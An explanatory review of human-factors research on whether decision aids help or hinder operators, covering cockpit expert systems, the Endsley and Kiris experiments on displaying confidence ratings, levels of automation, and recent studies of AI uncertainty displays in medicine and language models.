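# When decision aids lower performance: operators who must combine system advice with their own judgement

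## Operators, decision aids and the claim that advice can lower performance

A decision-support system, or decision aid, is a computer system that gives a person information or advice for a decision that the person still makes. Pilots, dispatchers, air traffic controllers and clinicians use such systems, and they often have information about the case that the computer lacks. In several experiments, a number of the early ones in military aviation, people who received advice took longer to decide, or made worse decisions, than people who received none. Designers have generally expected people to decide better with an aid than without one.

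*Information Presentation for Expert Systems in Future Fighter Aircraft* (Endsley and Kiris, 1993) describes a typical case, a task given to US Air Force pilots. The pilot sees a still picture of a tactical display with other aircraft marked on it, next to three options: attack one numbered target, attack a listed group, or attack all of them. An expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists, has rated each option, and the rating appears as a percentage, a word, a bar or a rank. The pilot has to click on one option as quickly as possible.

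The researchers simulated this expert system and based its advice on what ten experienced fighter pilots had told them. But the pilots who took the test had an average of 2,092 flight hours and could read the display themselves. Suppose a pilot would choose a single target, but the system ranks that option second. He can drop his plan, ignore the system, or check the display again to find out why they disagree. He has very little time to do that in the air.

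### Why designers wanted an expert system in the cockpit

The main reason for decision aids was overload. Gen. Ronald W. Yates, who managed the F-16 programme for the US Air Force, complained in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Toward the Totally Integrated Airplane* that the pilot now received huge amounts of compressed information from many sources at once: "Often, he doesn't know what to do first." Yates wanted something that would point out the threat most likely to kill the pilot if he did not deal with it immediately, rather than more sensors or switches.

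Better sensors did not solve the problem. Lt Cdr Llewellyn-Jones of the British Ministry of Defence explained why in *The Human-Electronic Crew* (1992), the proceedings of a workshop that the German, British and American air forces held in 1990. A helicopter crew hunting a submarine has little time to choose its sensors, decide where to put them and which mode to use, and piece together faint, intermittent signals. He warned that more automation often just produces more data.

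Crews were also shrinking. In a two-seat fighter, one person can watch the radar while the other flies, but the pilot of a single-seat fighter must do both. Engineers began to speak of an "electronic crewmember" or "black box back seater" that would do the second person's work. According to Forecast International's *AUSA 2025 and AI Piloting* (2025), DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started funding work towards one in 1983 under its Strategic Computing Program, with a plan for five expert systems working in tandem. The project became a separate programme, Pilot's Associate, in 1985. A 1987 abstract, *The Pilot's Associate*, describes a network of cooperating expert systems that would help manage information and control the aircraft.

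Lizza and colleagues told the 1990 workshop that the Lockheed version still ran about six times slower than real time at the end of the first phase. The second phase set out to close that gap. France, Britain and Germany had their own programmes. *The Human-Electronic Crew* (1995), the proceedings of a third workshop, records that some of the American results went into a similar project for US Army helicopters. Forecast International treats AlphaMosaic, battle-management software that Leidos has demonstrated on the F-15EX fighter, as a new attempt at the same idea.

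Almost everyone involved wanted the pilot to keep the final decision. When American engineers presented the electronic crewmember in Britain in 1987, audiences asked whether the pilot would always be in charge, and why a pilot would still be needed at all. Endsley and Kiris attributed the usual answer, that the human stays in charge, to "technical, practical and social reasons". On the technical side, Amalberti and Champigneux, who worked on the French aircraft maker Dassault's electronic copilot, reasoned that if a computer could always find the best solution, it might as well be connected to the aircraft and the pilot left out. Tactical expert systems were far from that good, so Dassault's system would only make proposals, and the pilot had to remain able to judge them. Group Captain G. A. Miller of the Royal Air Force, who gave the keynote address in 1994, added the military argument that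 people can surprise an enemy with a course of action that a computer might reject as illogical.

Pilots mostly agreed. Hicks and Ross interviewed eight British Aerospace test pilots with 31,400 hours in fast jets between them. All eight rejected a system that would throw the aircraft into a missile-avoiding turn without warning, though they would accept a prompt to turn. All of them held that the pilot must release the weapons himself. (Hicks and Ross caution that so small and so experienced a group may have been warier of automation than younger pilots.)

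In the same interviews, most of the pilots wanted to see some of the reasoning behind an automated decision, and Hicks and Ross noted that this might increase workload. For example, if a system reported a missile site on the ground, the pilots expected to wonder whether it really was a missile site, whether it had run out of missiles, and whether it was only shining its radar at them as a trick.

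### The claim as Endsley and Selcon put it

Mica Endsley and Stephen Selcon (1997) argued in *Situational Awareness in the Tactical Air Environment*, a paper for a US Navy symposium, that advice from a decision-support system is "a new source of information that must be combined with other information". They concluded that it adds to the decision problem "as much as assisting it". If the advice is ambiguous or incorrect, they held, the system is "far more likely to reduce human decision quality and speed".

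The paper makes two claims of different strength. The claim about combining advice with one's own judgement applies even to good advice, because the pilot still has to read it and reconcile it with what he already thinks. This extra work does not necessarily leave him worse off, since the advice may be worth the effort. The other claim does predict worse performance, but only when the advice is ambiguous or incorrect, and the paper does not report how often that happens. The phrase "as much as" is odd because, read literally, it makes the burden of advice equal to its benefit. That would be a quantitative finding, and the paper gives no number for it.

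Endsley and Selcon cite four works: Endsley and Kaber (1996), Endsley and Kiris (1995), Kibbe (1988) and Selcon (1990). The 1995 paper is a different study from the 1993 test with the three options. All four citations support a broader and more cautious sentence, that adding traditional expert systems "may not lead to the desired benefits". The sentences about combining advice and about ambiguous advice have no citations. Endsley or Selcon wrote or co-wrote three of the four works, and only one of the four had appeared in a journal. This doesn't make the claim false, but anyone who cites the 1997 paper is citing a summary written largely by the people whose results it summarises.

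The 1997 paper compared two displays, one of which drew the zones where enemy missiles could reach the pilot. It did not test a recommendation either, and it left a direct comparison with expert systems to future research.

In the same passage, Endsley and Selcon also warn about complacency, and about people who lose track of events and then have to take over when automation fails. That is a separate problem because it comes from having too little to do with the task, as when a pilot takes over from a failed autopilot. A pilot with three ranked options is already involved in the task and has to decide how much weight to give the ranking.

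### Lower than what?

A claim that advice lowers performance needs a point of comparison, and discussions often confuse three. The unaided baseline is how well the same kind of person does the same task without the aid. The aid alone is the performance from always following the system's recommendation. The best possible combination is the performance a person could reach by using both the advice and their own judgement as well as anyone can.

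Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person working alone on a task with two possible answers gets 70% of cases right, the aid gets 80% right, and the two together get 75% right. Together they do five percentage points better than the person alone and five worse than the aid alone, so the result can accurately be reported as a gain or a loss, depending on the baseline.

The best possible combination depends on whether the person and the aid go wrong in the same cases. If their errors are independent, 100 decisions divide like this:

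| Person alone | Aid alone | Decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 56 |
| right | wrong | 14 |
| wrong | right | 24 |
| wrong | wrong | 6 |

The person or the aid, or both, are right in 94 cases, so the pair can score at most 94%. To do that, the person would have to know which of them is right in all 38 disagreements. Someone who cannot tell does best by always siding with the aid, which gives 56 + 24 = 80%, the same score as the aid alone. The pair in the example scored 75%. If they kept the 56 answers on which both were right, they got only 19 of the 38 disagreements right, the number expected from tossing a coin. The advice helped, but the person gained nothing from one source being better than the other.

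The right comparison for aided operators depends on the decision being made. An air force deciding whether to install an aid needs to compare them with operators working without it. Someone considering removing the operator from the decision needs to compare them with the aid alone. A designer can compare them with the best combination of operator judgement and system advice to see how much room for improvement is left. Endsley and Selcon write that bad advice reduces human decision quality and speed, which most naturally means that operators do worse with the advice than without it. Evidence that aided operators do worse than the aid alone would not support that claim.

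Whether advice helps or harms performance can depend on how people receive it. Endsley and Kiris describe a 1986 study in which Aretz and colleagues gave people an expert system during a simulated flight. When they had to request the advice, the effort of asking was enough to lower their performance on the mission. When the advice appeared automatically, they did better than with no advice. The loss seems to have come much more from the effort of requesting the advice than from any flaw in it.

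### Speed, accuracy and confidence

"Performance" is just as loose a word. The 1993 test separately recorded how long people took to decide, which option they chose, and how confident they were in their choices on a scale from 1 to 10. The way the display showed the system's ratings changed how long people took, but it did not reliably change what they chose or how confident they felt. Whether the display affected performance therefore depends on which of these outcomes counts as performance.

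A delay of a few seconds can be fatal when a missile is in the air but may hardly matter when a clinician is reviewing a chart. Accuracy is hard to measure because someone has to decide which answer was right. Endsley and Kiris treated the option that their simulated system recommended as the best one. This is reasonable in a study of displays, but it guarantees the aid alone a perfect score, so a comparison with the aid alone is not very informative.

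Endsley and Selcon, drawing on work by Endsley and Jones, argue that confidence matters because it determines whether a person acts on what he believes. A pilot who understands the situation correctly and trusts his understanding will probably do well. If he lacks confidence, he hesitates and his knowledge is wasted. A pilot who misunderstands the situation but doubts himself will hold back and look for more information, which takes time but may save him. The dangerous case is the pilot who is wrong and confident, because he acts boldly and tends to draw others into his mistake. An aid that raised confidence without raising accuracy would make that case more likely.

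### Four functions and situation awareness

Aids also differ in which part of the decision they take over. One can divide the work into four functions. Monitoring means taking in the state of the world from displays and other sources. Generating, or option generation, means producing possible courses of action. Selecting means choosing one of them, and implementing means carrying it out. A level of automation specifies how these functions are divided between person and computer.

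With the three ranked options, the computer generates the options and the pilot selects one. Both monitor the situation, since the advice and the pilot's own view rest on the same tactical picture. The pilot would also implement the choice, though Endsley and Kiris also consider systems that carry out an action on his command. He might well have thought of a fourth option, but the screen gave him no way to select it. Other designs let the person and computer generate options jointly, and there is no reason to expect the same effects from them.

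Good monitoring should produce situation awareness. Endsley's definition, which Mulgund and colleagues quote in the proceedings of the same Navy symposium, has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. A fighter pilot at the first level sees four aircraft on the display. At the second, he understands that two are hostile and close enough to shoot. At the third, he foresees that one of those two will be behind him in half a minute.

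Endsley and Selcon propose that designers improve operators' situation awareness and leave out recommendations. They argue that trained operators decide well once they understand the situation, and that most of their difficulty lies in gaining and keeping that understanding. In support, they state that problems with situation awareness account for over 88% of aviation accidents involving human error. That figure probably has a narrower scope. Endsley (2000), in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, gives 88% for accidents of major air carriers between 1989 and 1992, a different setting from air combat. Even a perfect figure would show only that situation awareness often fails, not that a recommendation makes matters worse.

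A more direct argument is that a recommendation can worsen the pilot's understanding of the situation. Endsley and Kiris point out that pilots used to know how far to trust a reading because they knew which sensor it came from and what that sensor's weaknesses were. An expert system that merges the data before giving advice is likely to hide this information, so the pilot must also weigh the advice, with less basis for judging it.

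## The time needed to weigh a system's stated probabilities

If an expert system doesn't show which sensor its advice came from, designers can partly compensate by showing the pilot the system's stated probabilities. Expert systems generally give each option a probability of being correct under their own rules and recommend the option with the highest. Emerson, Reising and Britten-Austin, writing about the electronic crewmember in 1987, described two ways of handling those probabilities. The computer could display them beside the options and leave the pilot to choose, or it could apply preprogrammed rules and choose for him. The second way saves the pilot a decision but may deprive him of information he needs later in the flight. Endsley and Kiris report that many pilots preferred to see the probabilities and make the decision themselves.

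That preference assumes that people can use a probability once they see it. Kidd and Cooper doubted this in 1985, after observing that people who used an expert system to diagnose faults did not easily understand numerical probabilities. They thought that turning the numbers into categories might help somewhat, but would also tell users less about the knowledge behind the recommendation. They wanted designers of any such display to ask whether its scale was too coarse or too fine, whether it affected performance, whether users understood it, and whether anyone needed it.

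At the 1990 workshop recorded in *The Human-Electronic Crew*, Steve Selcon and Robert Taylor of the Royal Air Force's Institute of Aviation Medicine said that people are poor at combining several uncertain sources by formal statistics, while computers are good at it. They therefore wanted the computer to combine the sources and the pilot to judge the integrated result by rules of thumb. The pilot still needs time to compare that result with his own view of the situation.

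### Clear and unclear probabilities

In a conference paper of the same year, *Decision Support in the Cockpit: Probably a Good Thing?*, Selcon tested the effect of displaying probabilities. According to Endsley and Kiris, he found that probabilities from an expert system sped up decisions and raised people's confidence only when the figures differed clearly between options. When the figures were close and the right choice was unclear, people took longer than they did without probabilities.

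A driving scenario that Endsley and Kiris adapted from Selcon's work helps to explain why. The driver has reached the edge of a town, is running late, and can afford four gallons of petrol. The screen offers three routes:

| Route | Petrol needed | Estimated time | System's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 4.2 gallons | 2 h 10 min | 25% |
| Two-lane highway | 3.2 gallons | 2 h 30 min | 63% |
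| One-lane main road | 3.0 gallons | 3 h 5 min | 12% |

A driver who works this out for herself will choose the highway, because the freeway needs more petrol than she can afford and the main road takes 35 minutes longer. She then compares the order of the three percentages with her own ranking. The two match, and she clicks. She may even save time, because she can stop checking her sums once she sees the 63%.

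Suppose the system had given 63% to the freeway. She would have to find out whether she had misread the petrol limit or the system had failed to account for it, but the percentage doesn't show why the system rated the freeway so highly. Resolving a conflict like this probably takes longer than reading the figures.

With figures of 36%, 34% and 30%, she has the same amount to read but gets almost no reassurance. If she was sure of the highway, the near tie may make her wonder what she has missed and go back to the problem.

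One can write the change in decision time as a sum:

change in time = r + p × d − s

Here r is the time needed to read the figures and compare them with one's own ranking, p is the chance that they conflict with it, d is the time needed to resolve a conflict, and s is the average time saved when the figures let a person stop thinking earlier. The next two examples use invented values, with r at 2 seconds and d at 6 seconds in both. If the figures are clear, conflict with the driver's view one time in ten, and save her 4 seconds on average, she decides 1.4 seconds faster. If they are nearly equal, conflict with her view three times in ten, and save her no time, she decides 3.8 seconds more slowly.

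Whether the extra time is wasted depends on what the pilot knows. If the figures are 36%, 34% and 30% and she has no information that the system lacks, choosing the first option over the second raises her chance of being right by two percentage points, so she might as well choose quickly. If she has noticed something that the system has not, a few more seconds may be worth it, because in a near tie her own information can easily change the answer. Endsley and Kiris describe effects on time and confidence, but not whether Selcon's slower subjects chose better or worse.

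Endsley and Selcon later claimed that ambiguous advice lowers both the quality and the speed of decisions. Selcon's result therefore supports only the part about speed. It also shows a gain in speed when the figures are clear, so the net effect of such a system depends on how often its options are close.

### Five displays, two tasks

Endsley and Kiris tested whether the way a system shows its confidence affects how much time people need to use it. The test with fighter pilots and three options was one part of their experiment. They recruited 45 male US Air Force pilots and 45 students at Texas Tech University. Everyone completed ten aircraft scenarios, then six driving scenarios. Each driving scenario consisted of a paragraph to read and a list of options.

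One group saw the system's confidence in each option as a percentage, a second as "high", "medium" or "low", a third as a thermometer-like bar, and a fourth as a rank from 1 to 3. A control group saw no ratings. If the participants were divided equally, each of the five groups had eighteen people, nine pilots and nine students.

With two tasks, the researchers could compare experts with novices. Three quarters of the pilots had trained in tactical aircraft and a third reported combat experience, whereas the students had never flown. But the students could drive, so they were not novices on the driving task. Endsley and Kiris expected all four kinds of rating to speed up decisions and raise confidence. They also expected students to rely on the system in the aircraft task, where the students had no other basis for a decision.

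Only one of the four kinds of rating shortened decisions reliably over the two tasks together:

| Display of the system's confidence | Mean time, both tasks | Aircraft task, compared with no ratings | Driving task, compared with no ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 14.7 s | slower | no significant difference |
| Bars | 14.0 s | slower | no significant difference |
| No ratings (control) | 12.9 s | – | – |
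| Ranks | 12.3 s | no significant difference | faster |
| High, medium or low | 10.0 s | no significant difference | faster |

People who saw words decided 2.9 seconds faster than the control group and 4.7 seconds faster than people who saw percentages. The percentage and bar groups both took longer on average than the control group, but the differences are statistically significant only in the aircraft task, not over both tasks together.

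The sum above may explain the difference between the tasks, though Endsley and Kiris did not test this. A driving scenario requires some reading and arithmetic, so a simple rating can save a fair amount of work. In the aircraft task, people look at a picture and decide in about eleven seconds, so there is less work to save, and a percentage or a bar takes time to read.

The effect of format also depended on experience. Words made the students significantly faster than the control group, but no format had a significant effect on the pilots when Endsley and Kiris combined the two tasks. Of all the combinations, students reading percentages in the driving task were the slowest, with a mean of 23.2 seconds, and pilots reading words in the aircraft task were the fastest, with a mean of 8.7 seconds. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the finer detail of percentages and bars slowed novices "quite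 a bit" and was less of a problem for experts. The general claim about advice is mainly about trained operators, and these results give little reason to think that a percentage slows a pilot much.

Their finding about words has become common advice. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025), a collection of guidelines, suggests that designers rank results or use categories with a clear meaning instead of raw confidence values, except where people expect numbers. The guidelines treat ranks and categories as similar solutions, but participants in the 1993 experiment were 2.3 seconds faster with words than with ranks. Both formats also hide how far apart the options are. Ranks show options at 36% and 34% as first and second, just as they would options at 90% and 5%. Users may decide faster partly because they don't see that the choice is close.

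### Faster or slower, but the same choices

People who could see which option the system favoured chose it no more often than the control group did. What did matter was the task and who was doing it:

| | Non-optimal choices, aircraft task | Non-optimal choices, driving task |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 42.0% | 8.8% |
| Pilots | 23.0% | 4.6% |

"Optimal" again means the option that the system rated highest. The students in the aircraft task had no training in air combat, and four of the five groups could see the answer. They still chose another option in 42% of cases. Endsley and Kiris suggest that the students either did not trust the system or did not care about the outcome.

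They also suggest that the students were simply guessing, which would explain why they were about as fast as the pilots. But random guessing among three options would be wrong two thirds of the time, and the students did much better. Since the ratings made no difference to their choices, they probably used common sense, for example by looking at which aircraft were close.

Endsley and Kiris inferred that people used the ratings indirectly, together with their own reasoning. The faster times with words are better evidence for this than the slower times with percentages, which could also come from people reading a percentage and then ignoring it. Reading a word can save time only if it replaces some other work. Perhaps people formed a view, saw "high" next to the option they already favoured, and stopped looking, which would save time without changing their choice.

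These results give an air force little reason to show probabilities at all, as Endsley and Kiris themselves concluded. They advised designers to use categories when speed matters, but thought it might be better to find ways to inform the pilot without probabilities. Klein and Calderwood had proposed analogies and typical cases in 1986, but Endsley and Kiris could not see how to apply that approach to many kinds of system.

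### How far to trust the 1993 experiment

The experiment has no unaided baseline, since the control group saw the same three computer-generated options as everyone else and lacked only the ratings. It can therefore show the effect of adding confidence ratings to a list of options, but not whether people would have done better or worse without the system. Readers who ask whether advice harms performance usually want to know the latter.

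Endsley and Kiris also did not test Selcon's main finding. They compared formats, tasks and types of people, but did not separate scenarios with clear probabilities from scenarios with close ones. If percentages helped in the clear cases and hurt in the close ones, the two effects would partly cancel out in the average.

A more technical problem with the statistics is that Endsley and Kiris treated each response time as if it had come from a different person. Ninety people responded to sixteen scenarios each, which produced 1,440 times, and 1,425 remained after Endsley and Kiris discarded 15 because of distractions and apparent errors. (They report 1,405 error degrees of freedom, a count of the independent pieces of information left for estimating random variation. That is 1,425 minus the 20 combinations of format, task and type of subject, which shows that they counted every time as independent.)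 But sixteen times from one person are not independent, because a slow, careful student is likely to be slow in most scenarios. If one group happens to contain several such students, its mean will be high whatever the display looks like.

How much this matters depends on how similar one person's times are. Statisticians express the similarity as a correlation, ρ, between 0 (a person's times are no more alike than times from different people) and 1 (they are identical). With sixteen times per person, the variance of a group's mean is larger than the independent analysis assumes by a factor of

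1 + (16 − 1) × ρ

The test statistic for the effect of format, F = 13.99, shrinks by about the same factor. With about 80 degrees of freedom, a more accurate figure for 90 people, F must exceed roughly 2.5 to be significant. The reduced F is above that threshold if ρ is below about 0.3. Endsley and Kiris do not report ρ, and a value of 0.3 would not be surprising for response times.

The individual comparisons weaken more. The standard error of the difference between two formats is about 0.7 seconds in the published analysis, but about 1.6 seconds if ρ is 0.3. With the larger standard error, the 4.7 seconds by which words were faster than percentages is still nearly three standard errors, and probably a real difference. The 2.9 seconds by which words were faster than no ratings is less than two standard errors, and the 1.8 seconds by which percentages were slower than no ratings could easily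 be chance. The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that words are faster to use than percentages, but only weak evidence that either is faster or slower than showing no ratings.

The finding that format did not change choices is more credible in one respect, because the test was prone to false positives and still showed no difference. But each format had only about 180 choices in the aircraft task, so the test could have missed a difference of nearly ten percentage points between two formats, which would matter a great deal in combat.

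The abstract also misreports what affected people's confidence in their own decisions. It lists both the coding of the system's confidence and the subject's level of experience, but the analysis shows no such effect of coding (p = .625), and the effect of experience falls short of the usual significance threshold (p = .075). The discussion section is consistent with the analysis. Only the task made a significant difference, with a mean confidence rating of 7.1 out of 10 for the aircraft scenarios and 7.6 for the driving ones.

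This null result is not strong evidence against Selcon's finding that clear probabilities raised confidence, because Endsley and Kiris asked for only one confidence rating, at the end of each task. A person who felt surer in the clear cases and less sure in the close ones might well have given the same overall rating as someone who saw no probabilities.

### When people have to ask for the advice

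Aretz, Guardino, Porterfield and McClain did include a control group without advice in their simulated flight experiment, *Expert System Advice: How Should It Be Given?* (1986). Endsley and Kiris report that requested advice lowered performance in this experiment and automatic advice improved it.

Requesting advice adds work before the pilot has read any of it. While flying, he has to notice that he could use help, decide that it is worth asking, and operate a control. Automatic advice removes those steps, but he still has to read the advice and compare it with his own judgement. If this remaining work always outweighed the benefit of the advice, automatic advice would have lowered performance too, but it raised it.

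Morris, Rouse and Frey suggested in 1984 that advice would help beginners most, since they have less experience to draw on. Aretz and colleagues found that even highly expert pilots benefited in the flight task, and attributed this to the large amount of information everyone had to process. An overloaded expert can gain from advice that he could have worked out with more time. The pilots in the 1993 experiment looked at a still picture and had nothing else to do, which is about the least favourable setting for an aid meant to relieve overload.

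The two experiments measured different things, so they don't contradict each other. Mission performance covers everything the pilot does during the flight. If advice makes one decision two seconds slower but frees attention for flying, overall performance can still improve. In a test that records only the time per decision, the same advice would appear to lower performance.

### Displayed confidence in recent AI systems

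Recent experiments have measured more directly how much time a disagreement with the AI adds, because people in them commit to an answer before they get the AI's. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), 81 people made medical self-diagnoses with an AI that spoke its recommendation aloud. They took 2.7 seconds on average to reach a final decision after an AI voice had confirmed their first diagnosis, and 6.0 seconds after it had contradicted them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people's second choice took 54% as long when the AI agreed with their first as when it disagreed.

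In the second of these experiments, each doubling of the time people took over their first choice went with a 26% increase in the time they took over their second. People who were slower at first may have been less sure of their answer and so spent more time on the AI's suggestion. Both results fit the account of conflict given above, but they come from comparing agreement with disagreement, so they do not show how long people would have taken with no AI.

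Clinicians also took longer when an AI reported lower confidence in its answer. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 healthcare professionals, most of them radiologists, to classify ultrasound images of breast tissue as healthy, benign or malignant. They worked first alone, then with an AI's suggestion, and then with both the suggestion and the AI's probability for each of the three answers. The AI was right 81% of the time. When its highest probability was under 90%, clinicians took longer than they did with a suggestion alone (p = .009). A probability of 90% or more did not make them faster (p = .818).

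This looks like the slowing that Selcon found, without the speeding up. But images on which an AI is unsure are often difficult, and a radiologist might take longer over them whatever the screen showed. To separate the effect of the stated probability from that of the image's difficulty, an experimenter would have to show the same image with a high probability to some clinicians and a low one to others. Every participant also went through the stages in the same order, with the suggestions without probabilities before those with them, so practice or fatigue could affect the comparison.

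The study's finding that high AI confidence made clinicians less accurate, which Rezaeian and colleagues attribute to over-reliance, is probably due to a mistake in the table. The estimated change in accuracy is −0.015 for high confidence (p = .020) and −0.087 for low confidence (p = .675). For both to be correct, the second estimate would need a standard error about thirty times as large as the first, but the two standard errors are almost equal for the other three outcomes in the table (trust, agreement and time). Swapping the two p-values makes the standard errors for accuracy almost equal as well, at about 0.036. The study would then show that clinicians did worse on images where the AI was unsure, as one would expect with difficult images.

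Some ways of showing uncertainty improve decisions. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) tested conformal prediction, a method in which the AI gives a short list of possible answers instead of a number. The method sets the length of the list so that the right answer is on it a fixed share of the time. A long list therefore means that the AI is unsure. People who received these lists were more accurate than people who received lists of a fixed length, even though the right answer was on both kinds equally often. In most comparisons they were neither faster nor slower. The paper's explanation, which is close to the one given here for Selcon's result, is that a shortlist saves time but processing it can use up the time saved.

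The question of format also arises with language models, because uncertainty can vary between parts of an answer several sentences long. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer written in advance by a language model. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and a third saw uncertain words shaded in red. A baseline group saw only the answers.

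None of the three displays reliably improved accuracy, and the researchers suspect that the questions were too hard. The most detailed displays did not make people more careful either. Shading words to mark where the model was unsure made people agree with it more often, and scores for each step led people to do fewer internet searches and open fewer of the links they could have used to check.

As in 1993, the control group still saw what the computer had produced, so the experiment tests uncertainty labels and not the help of a language model. The labels differed in their source as well as their level of detail. The scores for answers and steps came from the model's own estimates of its uncertainty, and the shading came from the probabilities with which it had generated each word. Villavicencio and colleagues accepted this because, in practice, each level of detail needs its own method.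 The effect of shading could therefore come from the word probabilities as much as from the level of detail.

The same experiment found a clear drop in people's confidence in their own answers when they saw a score for the whole answer or for each step. Other studies found similar results. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's confidence in their decisions was about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants who tried a prototype for planning nurses' shifts felt surer of their decisions when the design did not display uncertainty than when it did.

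Lower confidence can usefully make people check wrong answers, but it can also make them hesitate over right ones. In the nurse-scheduling study, among the sixteen people who used a design with AI advice but no explanations, those who were more confident in their decisions accepted fewer of the AI's suggestions (ρ = −.669). This evidence is only suggestive, because the sample is small and it is unclear whether confidence led people to reject advice or rejecting advice made them confident. If confidence does affect how much advice people accept, a display of uncertainty could reduce acceptance by making the advice look weaker, but also increase it by making people less willing to rely on their own judgement.

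## Sharing a decision with a computer: two experiments on levels of automation

The 1993 experiment had no unaided baseline, but two later experiments by Endsley and her colleagues included people who did the whole task by hand. These experiments also varied how much of the decision the computer took over, so we can examine which kinds of help cause problems.

### A navigation system that stops working

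*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) studies people who have to take over when an expert system fails. An operator is "out of the loop" when a machine controls the process and he only watches it. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) gives the example of a Boeing 747 that nearly crashed into the Pacific. One engine was gradually losing power, and the crew did not notice because the autopilot kept correcting for it. When the autopilot could no longer correct for it, the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it.

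The 1995 experiment used a less dramatic task, navigation by car. An expert system helped at one of five levels:

| Level | Expert system | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| Manual control | does nothing | decides and acts |
| Decision support | recommends an option | decides and acts, with or without the recommendation |
| Consent required | chooses an option | must agree before the system acts |
| Veto possible | chooses an option and acts on it | can stop it |
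| Full automation | chooses and acts | has no part in the decision |

When the expert system failed, people had to decide for themselves. Those who had worked with automation took longer, and slower decisions were associated with poorer situation awareness. They still perceived the basic facts of the journey but had a weaker grasp of what those facts meant, so the loss was in comprehension, the second of Endsley's three levels. How much awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept.

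Endsley and Kiris attribute this mainly to a shift from active to passive processing. A driver who has to work out a route must first understand where she is, how much petrol she has and how late she is running. If she only has to agree to a route, she can accept it without thinking about any of that. This explanation is plausible, but poor awareness and slow decisions may have occurred together without one causing the other. People who had just lost their navigation system may also have been slow because they needed a moment to realise that it was gone, or because they had had less practice at choosing routes.

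The slowing that Endsley and Kiris emphasise came after the expert system had failed, when operators had no recommendation to read or weigh. Combining advice with their own judgement therefore cannot have caused it, although people cite this study more often than any other for the claim that advice slows decisions. The study does support the more cautious claim for which Endsley and Selcon cited it.

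How much a loss after failure matters depends on how often the system fails. If f is the share of decisions that people have to make just after a failure, the average change in decision time is

(1 − f) × change while the system works + f × change after it fails

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aid saves 2 seconds per decision when it works but adds 20 seconds after a failure, which affects one decision in fifty. It still saves about 1.6 seconds per decision on average. That average is a poor guide for an airline, though, because a slow decision may come when an engine has failed and the aircraft is already losing height.

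### Ten ways to divide a task

The evidence on advice from a working system comes from the other experiment. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) defined ten levels of automation by assigning four functions to the person, the computer or both: monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Sheridan and Verplanck had published a ten-level scale in 1978 for controlling undersea equipment remotely. Endsley and Kaber wanted levels that would also suit piloting, air traffic control and manufacturing, where operators must divide their attention among several tasks and have little time for any of them.

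| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual Control | person | person | person | person |
| 2. Action Support | both | person | person | both |
| 3. Batch Processing | both | person | person | computer |
| 4. Shared Control | both | both | person | both |
| 5. Decision Support | both | both | person | computer |
| 6. Blended Decision Making | both | both | both | computer |
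| 7. Rigid System | both | computer | person | computer |
| 8. Automated Decision Making | both | both | computer | computer |
| 9. Supervisory Control | both | computer | computer | computer |
| 10. Full Automation | computer | computer | computer | computer |

The computer's role in generating options does not grow steadily with the level number, although the numbering suggests a steady increase in automation. The computer generates the options alone under Rigid System, goes back to sharing the task with the person under Automated Decision Making, and generates them alone again under Supervisory Control. Performance plotted against level number can therefore rise and fall for reasons that have little to do with the total amount of automation.

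Kaber and Endsley's 1997 paper describes what appears to be the same experiment. Thirty university students played a simulation in which coloured boxes of different sizes moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. They earned points for eliminating a box and lost points if one reached the centre. A half-finished elimination earned nothing. There were always more boxes than anyone could deal with, so the students needed a strategy for choosing which to eliminate.

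An "option" in this task is a plan for which boxes to process and in what order. Under Batch Processing, the student devises the plan and queues the boxes, and the computer eliminates them. Under Decision Support, the computer also proposes a plan, which the student can accept or replace with her own. Under Rigid System, she can only choose among the computer's proposals.

Each student played four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation simulated failures by handing the task back three times, at random intervals, for one minute of manual control. In the other two, the researchers froze the simulation at three random moments and asked the students what was on the screen, what it meant and what would happen next. This procedure, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, measures what people know during a task instead of asking them afterwards how aware they felt.

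### When both propose the options

Help with implementation improved performance most. Students dealt with considerably more boxes under Action Support and Batch Processing than under Manual Control. Endsley and Kaber also found that performance was significantly worse when person and computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone. This result bears most directly on decision aids, since most people take decision support to mean a system that proposes a plan to someone who is already making one.

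If students had followed the computer's plan some of the time and their own the rest of the time, one would expect them to score between what the computer and the students would each have scored alone. They did worse than either, so they must have lost something by sharing the decision, such as time.

To see whether sharing is responsible, one has to compare levels that differ in option generation and nothing else. Batch Processing, Decision Support and Rigid System are the cleanest such set: in all three, the person selects and the computer implements. The table of levels contains two more pairs of this kind:

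| Comparison | Change in who generates options | Boxes dealt with, according to the 1997 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Batch Processing and Decision Support | person → both | fewer under Decision Support |
| Action Support and Shared Control | person → both | fewer under Shared Control |
| Decision Support and Rigid System | both → computer | no separate comparison |
| Automated Decision Making and Supervisory Control | both → computer | no separate comparison |

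The loss appears between Batch Processing and Decision Support, and again between Action Support and Shared Control. Because two independent pairs agree, a peculiarity of one level is less likely to be the cause. However, Kaber and Endsley report the difference between the four shared levels and the two levels with human planning, and give no means or test statistics for either pair, so readers cannot tell whether Decision Support lowered students' performance by two boxes per trial or by twenty.

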